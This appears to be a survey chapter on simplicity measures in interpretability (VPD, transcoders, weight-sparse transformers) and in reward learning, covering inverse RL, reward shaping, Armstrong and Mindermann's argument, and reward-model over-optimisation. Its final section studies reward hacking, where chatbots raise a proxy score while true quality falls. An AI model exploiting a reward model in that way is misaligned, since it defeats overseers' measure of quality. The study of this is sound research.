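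The description is short for each input but not for the model as a whole. Each subcomponent takes 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so the 205 in the description for one input amount to 1% to 3% of the decomposed weights. All 9,972 take 15 million to 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million for the original matrices. VPD also doesn't count the size of the network that predicts causal importance. Based on the dimensions in the paper, that network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

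VPD gave a better trade-off between sparsity and loss than transcoders trained in the standard way, under three ways of counting active parts. But VPD trains on the model's final output, whereas transcoders usually learn to reproduce each layer separately. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained the transcoders on the final output too, VPD no longer did better. The best per-layer transcoders then raised the loss by 0.18 when they replaced all four MLP layers, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD.

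Those transcoders depended heavily on the conditions they had trained under. The ones that raised the loss by 0.18 had always received the original model's activations as input. When transcoders trained this way received activations containing earlier transcoders' errors, the loss rose by between 2.9 and 3.5. VPD's result stayed within the same range in both conditions, which suggests that its subcomponents follow the model's computation more closely than the transcoders do, though they reproduce the model's output less accurately.

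VPD also showed little sign of feature splitting. Runs that started with between half and four times as many subcomponents as the main run all ended with 6,500 to 7,000 in use. With transcoders, the number of latents in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size. Bushnaq and colleagues also compared the smallest and largest dictionaries, counting two parts as a match if the directions they write in had a cosine similarity above 0.5. In the small per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of latents had more than one match in the large one, compared with 2.7% of subcomponents for VPD.

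The 2.7% may partly reflect how rarely VPD's subcomponents match at all. The average similarity between a subcomponent's write direction and its best match in a run that differed only in random seed was 0.48, compared with 0.81 for per-layer transcoders with standard training. Other thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7 gave similar results, but the steady number of subcomponents in use is stronger evidence. The low agreement between seeds also makes it harder to claim that VPD has found the only correct set of mechanisms in the model, and Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a unique set exists.

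The subcomponents help explain some behaviour. In one attention layer, two subcomponents that spanned several heads jointly directed attention to recent tokens. Removing their interaction eliminated that attention in every head where it had been moderate or strong. Bushnaq and colleagues also edited one subcomponent by hand so that the model completed emoticons with a surprised face, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects.

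### Short weights, complicated computation

Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that rank and frequency are the right measures of simplicity. VPD shortens the description of the weights used on an input, but they ultimately want a short description of the computation, including how subcomponents interact at a nonlinear unit. For example, two subcomponents that write to the same ReLU unit can switch each other's effects on or off, and neither the rank penalty nor the frequency penalty measures that interaction directly. Bushnaq and colleagues say that finding a principled, general measure of a subcomponent's computational simplicity is an open problem.

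Their diagrams of the model's behaviour can show how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on a given text, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the diagrams alone.

### Training with few connections

Developers can also impose simplicity while a network is learning. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code with most weights at zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. This method limits L0 directly, so it avoids using an L1 penalty, which would shrink the remaining weights. They also set all but about a quarter of the activations to zero.

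To measure interpretability, researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right token. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss.

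The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark and another records which type it is. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

Understanding a circuit can help predict how the model will fail. One model averaged a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text to determine whether a list needed one or two closing brackets. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model fail on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. But the main parts of this circuit had 283 connections to the rest of the network, so it would probably have been hard to find without a specific task in mind.

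Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. Making a model sparser at a fixed size produced smaller circuits but worse predictions. Increasing the model's total size while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both. However, this also increases the description length, because specifying the position of each non-zero weight takes about 3.3 more bits for every tenfold increase in total size. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

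A small circuit may still misrepresent the model. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits do not match the model's "true computations". The search for circuits can allow such a mismatch because it freezes all the excluded nodes together, much like the ablation test that a lookup table can pass. Gao and colleagues did check that deleting a circuit badly hurts performance on its task, but they acknowledge that freezing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test.

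Later work studies individual weights instead of circuits for particular tasks. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* aims to explain these weights across the full training distribution with an automated pipeline built on language models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights have such explanations, far more than in dense models.

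Computation in dense models may also be sparser than people assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. If so, the neurons are a baseline that any learned decomposition of MLP layers should have to beat.

### What each method counts

Each method limits some part of the description and leaves the rest free:

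| Method | What it limits | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | Active latents per input | How the model computes the activations |
| APD | Components per input and their rank | Total number of components |
| SPD | Needed subcomponents per input | Unrelated circuits that share a subcomponent |
| VPD | Needed subcomponents and how often each is needed | Nonlinear interactions and the importance network |
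| Weight-sparse training | Non-zero weights | Positions and exact values of those weights |

VPD and weight-sparse training can therefore disagree about which of two matrices is simpler. A rank-one matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns can have 2.4 million non-zero weights, yet VPD counts it as one subcomponent. A matrix of the same size with one non-zero weight per row, each in a different column, has only 768 non-zero weights, but its rank is 768, so VPD needs at least 768 subcomponents. The sparse matrix is easier to trace from neuron to neuron, but the rank-one matrix is easier to summarise because it reads one direction and writes one direction.

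Leaving the exact values of weights free also matters in practice. The bracket circuit represents nesting depth by the strength of one activation, so a list of its connections doesn't fully explain it. Gao and colleagues note that when a feature's strength carries information, an explanation has to account for that strength as well as when the feature is active.

The choice between the methods also depends on whether the model already exists. VPD can analyse a trained model without changing it, whereas weight-sparse training produces a new one. Gao and colleagues tried to link a sparse model to a dense one by training the sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more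 likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect.

Neither approach guarantees that a short description exists. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that cannot be described simply. For such a model, VPD would have to use many subcomponents per input or leave out much of the model's behaviour, and a sparse model trained to replace the original would be less capable.

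## What makes a reward function simple, and can simplicity reveal what a person wants?

Even a short, accurate account of how a reward model computes its scores would not show that the scores match what people want. Designers have to infer what people want from their choices and actions, and many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. One long-standing proposal is to prefer the simplest of these functions, but simplicity is harder to define for rewards than it looks, and the simplest function may not capture what the person wants.

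### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, an agent moves between states by taking actions. A reward function r assigns a number to each state or each move, and a policy π specifies which action to take in each state. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards, where a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The usual goal is to find the policy with the highest value for a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with an expert's policy and looks for a reward function that makes it optimal.

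The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) gives the example of a self-driving car. Nobody could list and weight everything a good driver cares about, but an algorithm might infer the weights from recordings of people driving. A reward function is usually shorter than the policy it explains and carries over better to new roads.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and noticed that it has too many solutions. If the reward is zero everywhere, or any other constant, every policy is optimal, so a constant reward explains any behaviour.

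They therefore looked for a reward that separates the expert's actions clearly from the alternatives and is zero in most states. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate the method. Let P_π be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the expert's policy. The values of the states are then v = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r, so each value is a weighted sum of the rewards. The method chooses r to maximise

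Σ_s [ expected v after the expert's action − expected v after the best other action ] − λ Σ_s |r(s)|

subject to two conditions. The expert's action must be at least as good as any other in every state, and no reward may be larger than a limit r_max in either direction. The problem can be written as a linear programme, so a standard solver finds the best solution without getting stuck at a worse one.

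Take a corridor of five states, numbered from left to right, where the agent can move left or right. A move into the wall at either end leaves it where it is. The expert always moves right, γ is 0.9 and r_max is 1. Adding up the gaps between the expert's action and the alternative gives

6.88 r(5) − 1.46 r(4) − 1.62 r(3) − 1.80 r(2) − 2.00 r(1)

Each unit of reward, positive or negative, also costs λ. A state therefore receives a non-zero reward only if its coefficient is larger than λ:

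| λ | r(1) | r(2) | r(3) | r(4) | r(5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1.7 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With λ between 2 and 6.88, the method selects a single goal at the right-hand end. Above 6.88, it returns the useless zero reward. Zhu and colleagues prove that every such problem has a threshold of this kind, and suggest setting λ just below it to find the simplest reward.

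But the expert might have been running away from a fire in state 1. A reward of −1 in state 1 and zero elsewhere also makes moving right optimal, and it has the same L1 penalty as a goal in state 5. The method selects the goal only because it separates the expert's actions more clearly from the alternatives (6.88 against 2). If a new exit opened beyond the fire, an assistant that had learned the goal reward would have no reason to keep the person away from the fire.

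Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a 16 × 16 grid, giving it the optimal policy for a known reward. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where 1 would mean they were identical up to scale. The optimal policy for the recovered reward matched the expert's in 94% of states. This is a favourable test because the expert made no mistakes. When an expert's actions conflict, for example because they serve different goals at different times, the method is likely to return a reward of zero. Zhu and colleagues handle changing goals by dividing the behaviour into periods and inferring a reward for each.

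Another approach keeps all the candidate reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir combine prior knowledge with the expert's actions to produce a probability distribution over them. The prior can favor simple rewards.

### Equivalent rewards that differ in simplicity

An L1 penalty depends on how someone happens to write down the reward, because rewards that lead to the same behaviour can have very different penalties. The best-known way to produce such rewards is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, analysed. One assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to each state and changes the reward for a move from s to s′ to

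r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode, most of the added terms cancel. The first move adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, discounted by γ, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which cancels the first move's γΦ(s₁). If the potential is zero in every state that ends the episode, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent can't affect where it starts, so every policy's value changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

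Suppose the corridor episode now ends when the agent reaches state 5, and the reward is 1 for the move from 4 to 5 and zero for all other moves. Leaving out the move into the left-hand wall, there are seven possible moves. One potential is minus the distance to the goal, so it runs from −4 in state 1 to 0 in state 5. Another is the value of walking straight to the goal, which is 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in the first four states and 0 in the last. With γ at 0.9, the rewards are:

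| Move | Original | Shaped by distance | Shaped by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 3 to 4 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 4 to 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.154 |
| 3 to 2 | 0 | −0.7 | −0.171 |
| 4 to 3 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.19 |
| **Non-zero entries** | **1** | **7** | **3** |
| **L1 sum** | **1** | **7.7** | **0.51** |

Shaping by distance makes every entry non-zero in a reward that had only one non-zero entry. Walking straight from state 1 to the goal earns 0.729 under the original reward and 4.729 under the shaped one. Stepping back from 2 to 1 along the way earns 0.590 and 4.590, so shaping adds 4 to the total for both paths.

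The column shaped by value defines the same task with no explicit goal, using only penalties for steps in the wrong direction. It has a lower L1 sum than the original but more non-zero entries, so it is simpler under L1 but not under L0.

Potential shaping doesn't preserve description length either. Assigning a random 32-bit potential to each of a million states can add up to 32 million bits to the reward's description without changing any choice between policies. The 50-point bonus for questions containing "please" is also potential shaping, with a potential of −50 at the start of those conversations and zero once the chatbot has answered.

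Other bonuses can change which policy is best. Suppose a designer adds 1 for every move to the right in the corridor but subtracts nothing for moving back. An agent in state 4 could finish and earn 2, or step back and forth between 3 and 4 forever and earn 4.74 after discounting, so it would never reach the goal. Ng and colleagues prove that, without more knowledge of the environment, any added reward other than potential shaping can make the resulting policy suboptimal for the original task. They trace well-known failures of reward design to such bonuses.

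### Choosing one reward from each family

One way to stop shaping from affecting a comparison is to convert every reward to a canonical form, meaning a standard representative that is the same for all rewards that shaping can turn into one another. For example, one can fix a reference policy, compute its value V(s) under the reward in question, and use V as the potential:

C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s)

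Shaping the reward with a potential Φ lowers the reference policy's value in each state by Φ(s), so the two changes cancel in the formula. The formula therefore gives the last column for any of the three rewards in the table when the reference policy is "always move right".

Canonical forms matter for measuring the distance between two rewards. Skalse's *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* points out that rewards with the same preferences between policies can be arbitrarily far apart by ordinary distance, while rewards with opposite preferences can be arbitrarily close. In the corridor, the absolute differences between the original reward and the one shaped by distance add up to 6.7, although both rewards rank all policies identically. A reward of 0.001 at the goal and one of −0.001 differ by only 0.002 but rank the policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues' STARC framework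 avoids this problem by putting rewards into canonical form and scaling them to the same size before measuring the distance.

However, a canonical form isn't always simple. If the reference policy moves left or right at random, six of the seven entries are non-zero. A designer who wants a readable reward therefore has to search for one.

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, do this by finding the potential that minimises a chosen objective. They represent the potential as a table or a small neural network and train it by gradient descent, which only requires being able to evaluate the original reward. One objective is the average absolute reward, which favours sparse rewards, and another is the average change in reward from one move to the next, which favours smooth ones. They also use versions with log(1 + |x|) in place of |x|. Since a reward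 may be easy to understand for different reasons, they recommend showing people the best result for each objective.

In the corridor, shaping the reward by value gives the lowest L1 sum of any potential, so the L1 version of this search would return three small penalties instead of the single goal reward. In a corridor of ten or more states, the penalties would add up to more than 1, and the search would return the goal reward. Here too, the L1 sum is a surrogate for readability, and the reward it favors can depend on the size of the environment.

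Jenner and Gleave tested the method on 10 × 10 grids. They took a reward for reaching one square and disguised it with potentials based on distance or random numbers. Their search recovered a reward close to the original each time. It also recovered a simple but non-sparse reward for following a particular path.

The search worked less well on learned rewards. Jenner and Gleave trained reward models on artificial demonstrations and comparisons generated from the same simple rewards. On the grids, the models still looked noisy after the search. In mountain car, a standard task in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, the search simplified the learned rewards considerably but left some noise. That noise is probably error in the learned models, because the search removed simple disguises from the true mountain-car reward almost perfectly. Failing to find a simple equivalent can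 therefore be informative, because it suggests that the model has learned a different reward rather than the intended one in an unusual form.

The set of equivalent rewards can also be too large or too small for the purpose. Shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged but can make it much easier or harder to find, so the set is too large if it includes rewards under which an agent in training ends up behaving differently. The set can also be too small, because shaping preserves the order of policies in every environment, which is more than many applications need. For example, if a move succeeds one time in ten, a reward of 10 for success has the same expected value as a reward of 1 for every attempt. The two are interchangeable while that probability stays fixed, even though shaping may not be able to turn one into the other.

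*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) turns this into a general test. It describes all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies in a given task, and does the same for other quantities computed from rewards. One can then compare the changes that a source of data can't reveal with those that don't affect an application. People's comparisons between answers to the same question can't reveal the bonus for "please", but this doesn't matter for a chatbot that only has to pick the best answer to each question.

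### When the person makes mistakes

So far, we have assumed that the expert acts optimally. People make systematic mistakes, so their behaviour depends on how they plan as well as on what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether an observer could infer both together by choosing the simplest explanation of the person's behaviour.

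Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a planner p and a reward function R. The planner takes in a reward function and outputs a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π. To give the observer every advantage, they assume it already knows what the person would do in every situation.

Even then, behaviour alone places no restriction on the reward. If a planner p ignores its input and always outputs π, then (p, R) is compatible with π for any reward R. The observer also can't choose a policy that is safe whatever the reward is. A policy's regret is the value of the best policy minus its own value. For any policy, some reward gives it at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward. Suppose R is the reward with the largest gap in value between its best and worst policies.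 A policy's regret under R is its distance from the best value, and its regret under −R is its distance from the worst. These distances add up to the whole gap, so at least one is half of it or more.

This is a "no free lunch" theorem, one of a family of results showing that learning is impossible without assumptions. Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved the regret bound for agents that observe a corrupted reward. A reviewer for the NIPS conference, which accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's paper in 2018, thought that transferring the theorem took little work and that the paper's main contribution was its claim about simplicity. In other areas, a preference for short descriptions usually supplies the missing assumption, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't here.

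Suppose a shopper has to choose between two identical kettles at different prices. She buys the cheap one, except when the expensive one has a sale sign on it. Most people would say that she wants to save money and that the sign misleads her. The table lists this explanation and four others that predict exactly the same choices, along with the kettle that an assistant should buy for her if the explanation is right:

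| Reward | Planner | Buy if there is no sign | Buy if there is a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the cheap kettle, 0 for the other | Picks the highest reward, or the lowest if there is a sign | Cheap | Cheap |
| 0 for everything | Ignores the reward and follows her policy | Either | Either |
| 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Always picks the highest reward | Cheap | Expensive |
| −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Always picks the lowest reward | Expensive | Cheap |
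| −1 for the cheap kettle, 0 for the other | Picks the lowest reward, or the highest if there is a sign | Expensive | Expensive |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the pairs in the middle three rows degenerate. In the first, the planner contains the whole policy and the reward is empty. In the second, a greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward contains the whole policy. The third reverses the signs of that planner and reward, which gives a person who always does what she wants least. The last row of the table reverses the signs in the intended explanation, so that she wants to waste money and usually fails.

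### How short the degenerate explanations are

The formal argument uses Kolmogorov complexity and has two steps. From any compatible pair, a short program can recover the person's policy by applying the planner to the reward. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than any compatible pair. Conversely, a short program can turn the policy into a degenerate pair, for example by wrapping it in a planner that ignores its input and adding a reward of zero. Together, these steps imply that

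K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(any compatible pair) + c

where c is the combined length of the short programs.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is a million bits long, applying a planner to a reward takes 50 bits, and wrapping the policy as a degenerate pair takes 100. Every compatible pair must then be at least 999,950 bits long, because a shorter pair plus the 50 bits would give a program for the policy shorter than a million bits. The degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,100 bits, so it is within 150 bits of the minimum. A short program can also reverse both signs in the intended pair, so the pair with the opposite reward has almost the same complexity as the intended one.

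More observations can't separate these explanations, because all compatible planner-reward pairs predict every choice perfectly. Counting running time doesn't solve the problem either. A planner that ignores its reward runs as fast as the policy itself, so it also does well under Levin's complexity. The greedy planner is slower if it has to run the policy once for each possible action to find which one earns the reward, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a planner with access to the reward's source code could find the policy there and run it only once. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone still allows the pair with the empty reward, and limiting that of the planner alone still allows the pair with the greedy planner. Even if both halves had to be about equally complex, a pair could meet this condition by storing the policy for half the situations in the planner and for the other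 half in the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, and conjecture that the intended pair is much more complex. It has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, such as how much more an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what counts as a mistake also differ between cultures and individuals, and even with the order of the questions, which suggests that behaviour doesn't determine them. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to preferences without finding one. If the intended pair were 1,000 bits longer than a degenerate one, a simplicity prior would make it 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less probable.

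### How much the constant can hide

The argument works only in what Armstrong and Mindermann call a reasonable language, in which the wrapping and sign-reversing programs are short. The invariance theorem doesn't rule out languages that give the intended pair a one-symbol name. The same NIPS reviewer objected that the constant in their proof might be large, in which case an enormous number of other pairs could be as simple as the degenerate ones. The reviewer asked for an upper bound on the constant but expected the central claim to survive.

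Two explanations whose lengths differ by a small constant aren't equally probable either. If the intended pair were the shortest by 10 bits, a simplicity prior would make it at least 1,024 times as probable as its reversed twin, and a lead of 150 bits would make it at least 10⁴⁵ times as probable. But such a small difference depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for finding the largest number, a planner that maximises rewards is shorter to write. Engineers who minimise cost functions might use a language with a command for finding the smallest, and then the reversed pair could be shorter. Someone could choose the first language because people usually pursue what they want, but that choice would add a belief about people to the preference for short programs.

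### The comparison with physics

The argument might also prove too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe with laws and initial conditions, which resemble a planner and a reward. These explanations can be degenerate too. A law could ignore the initial conditions and output the whole history, or the initial conditions could contain the history and the law could read it out. A short program can construct either explanation from the history, so the complexity of each is within a constant of the shortest explanation's. Yet most people think that, with enough data, simplicity would point to the true laws.

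The reason may be that the degenerate law has to encode the history, and the shortest way to do that may be to state the true laws and initial conditions and run them. The degenerate explanation is then slightly longer than the true one, because it contains the true one plus a wrapper. The same could hold for people. If the shortest program for a person's policy applies the intended planner to the intended reward, then every degenerate pair built from the policy is the intended pair with something added, and a search through programs from shortest to longest would reach the intended pair first.

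Armstrong and Mindermann's evidence doesn't rule this out. They give good reasons to think that the intended pair is complex, but a person's policy is complex too, and the question is which has the shorter program. The best reply is that the intended pair contains information about the person's biases that the policy lacks. The intended pair determines how far each choice falls short of what the person wants, while the degenerate pairs assign either no mistakes or the same mistake every time. If no short program can calculate those shortfalls from the policy, the intended pair must contain extra information and so must be longer. But if the intended pair is itself the shortest program for the policy, a short program can calculate the shortfalls from that pair, so the reply is partly circular.

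There is still a reason to be less optimistic about people than about physics. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might describe neurons, habits and memories, with no part that corresponds to a planner or a reward. An observer would then have to decide which parts express what the person wants and which parts get in the way. Predicting behaviour doesn't require that decision, so accurate predictions wouldn't show that the observer had decided correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann's formal result, that degenerate explanations are nearly as short as any other, is much more secure than their conjecture about the intended explanation. But even if the conjecture is false, the intended planner-reward pair can be shorter than the degenerate ones only by about the length of the wrapper, so which pair is shortest depends on the choice of language.

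### Looking inside the head

An observer could also use evidence about how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has three kings and two tens, which only one hand can beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls, so the player with the better hand wins the money. She may want the money and have concluded from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. Both rewards explain the call, even though they are exact opposites.

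If Alice were a program, one could easily tell two versions of her apart by reading the code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. A simplicity measure based only on her actions can't distinguish them.

Reading the code settles the question only if the variable called "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. Signals in a brain have no labels, so someone has to establish what each one represents. Researchers who interpret neural networks have the same problem when they label a latent "starts with S" and later find that it doesn't fire on "short".

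In practice, it would help to ask Alice what she wants or to watch her in other situations, such as when she already knows Bob's cards. But her answers and other actions are part of her policy, so a degenerate pair can reproduce them too. An observer can infer what she wants from them only by assuming, for example, that she usually tells the truth or that she makes fewer mistakes when she has more information.

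### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions. They conclude that people must share many of these assumptions, because people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational.

In the kettle example, two assumptions rule out every explanation except the intended one. The first is that the shopper has a real preference and acts on it when there is no sign, so she can't be indifferent, do the opposite of what she wants, or want to waste money. The second is that a sale sign doesn't change how much she wants a kettle, so she can't want whatever she happens to buy. Neither assumption follows from her choices, and either could be wrong. She might, for example, enjoy buying things on sale. A realistic set of situations would also allow many more near-degenerate explanations, and ruling them all out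 by hand might amount to writing down the intended answer.

Most IRL methods already make a normative assumption. A common one is noisy rationality, the assumption that people choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Mistakes are then random, and serious ones are rare. This rules out the possibility that people consistently do the opposite of what they want, but it treats a systematic bias as a preference. For example, if a shopper reliably buys the expensive kettle when it has a sign, the assumption implies that the shopper likes signs. Armstrong and Mindermann think a promising compromise is to start with a noisily rational planner and let it adapt to the person's actual errors.

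The Bradley–Terry model makes the same assumption about people who compare a chatbot's answers. Suppose annotators sometimes choose a long wrong answer over a short correct one. They may value length, or they may want correct answers and find long ones more convincing. Standard training treats any consistent tendency of this kind as part of the reward, and simplifying the reward function doesn't reveal which explanation is true.

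Since no model of human behaviour will be exactly right, Skalse's research agenda examines how much an error in the model affects the inferred reward. A roughly accurate account of human irrationality would be good enough if small errors in the model led only to small errors in the reward, but if they could lead to large ones, Skalse writes, researchers should probably give up on IRL. For example, suppose a person values B 1.5 times as much as A but discounts the future steeply, with γ at 0.5. Offered A now or B one step later, they take A, because the delayed B is worth only 0.75 times as much. An algorithm that assumes γ is 0.9 would conclude that B is worth at most 1.11 times as much as A. It could even conclude, wrongly, that the person prefers A when both are available at once. The simplest reward that fits the choice would lead to this error, because it gives A a positive value and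 B a value of zero.

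## Do simplicity penalties make reward models harder to exploit?

Errors in an inferred reward do more damage once a chatbot is trained to maximize that reward. Researchers have tried several simplicity penalties to make such errors rarer or harder for the chatbot to find.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

Over-optimisation happens when the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. Measuring this takes so many quality judgements that getting them from people would be expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, optimised answers against a proxy,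 and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the chatbot and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the chatbot's weights. In both cases, they used the KL divergence to measure how far the answers had moved from the original chatbot's. For best-of-n, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed

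best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the best of 16 answers has a gold score of 0.99. The score peaks at 1.25 for the best of about 1,400 answers and falls to 1.16 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues had chosen the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers before they tested it on samples of up to 60,000.

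These results bear on the argument that simpler reward models are safer because they memorise fewer accidental patterns. The easiest version to analyse treats the proxy score as the gold score plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, an answer whose proxy score is s above average has a gold score that is, on average,

s × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

above average. With equal variances, a proxy gain of 4 brings a gold gain of 2. If a penalty cut the noise variance to a quarter, the gold gain would be 3.2. But in this model the gold score never falls as the proxy score rises. Since it did fall in the experiments, Gao and colleagues infer that the noise has a different distribution or that something else is also going wrong. A penalty that removes only ordinary noise would bring the two scores closer together but might not prevent the fall.

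### Larger reward models held up better

The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. With the same data and chatbot, larger proxies led to higher gold scores, so a designer who chose the smallest reward model for robustness would have got the worst result.

With fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Training for four passes over the same comparisons instead of one didn't change the gold score, but one pass over four times as many raised it substantially.

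*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that train the chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Smaller models, and models held more tightly to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length when they extrapolated. Adding a length correction to the objective did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

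However, the size of a network and the simplicity of its reward function are different things. A large pretrained model may already represent whether an answer is correct, while a small one may have to rely on the answer's length. These results are evidence against choosing small networks, but they don't show whether a simpler reward function inside a large network would be safer.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a model in which the gold score of every possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the reward model learns from M comparisons and the chatbot may move a KL divergence of K from its starting point, the average gain in gold score is at most

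σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. With σ = 1 and p = 0.01, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.26, and a million allow 4.45. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the ceiling by only 37%. The formula also implies that K should grow roughly as ln(pM), because a chatbot that moves further risks over-optimisation.

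The test used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxy models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted growth with data fitted the gold scores closely, with an R² of 97% to 99%.

The ceiling applies however one trains the reward model, so in this setting no simplicity penalty could lift results above it. But the proof assumes that one answer's score gives no information about another's. The correctness rule breaks this assumption because it applies even to answers nobody has compared. A simplicity penalty is supposed to help find such rules. The close fit supports the predicted shape of the curve, but a better reward model could still raise the whole curve.

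### Limiting what the reward model keeps

Developers usually limit reward hacking by adding a penalty on the KL divergence between the chatbot and its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that this worked much like stopping training early. The gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty, although they warn that the result may depend on training settings. A simplicity penalty on the reward model therefore needs to do better than a standard reward model combined with either a KL penalty or early stopping.

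Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, made this comparison for InfoRM, a reward model with an information bottleneck, which penalises the information that its latent representation keeps about the answer. For each answer x, an encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution q(s | x), and a small network turns a sample s from it into a score r. If w is the chosen answer and l the rejected one, training minimises

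ln(1 + e^−(r_w − r_l)) + β [ KL(q(s | w) ‖ N) + KL(q(s | l) ‖ N) ]

where N is a standard Gaussian. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

Miao and colleagues also add a penalty while training the chatbot, because answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking tended to be outliers in InfoRM's latent space. The chatbot then maximises r − γD, where r is the reward, γ sets the penalty's weight, and D is the Mahalanobis distance of an answer's latent representation from those of the original chatbot's answers. This distance measures a shift in each direction relative to how much the original answers vary in that direction. If their standard deviation is 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a shift of 2 counts as a distance of 1 in the first and 20 in the second.

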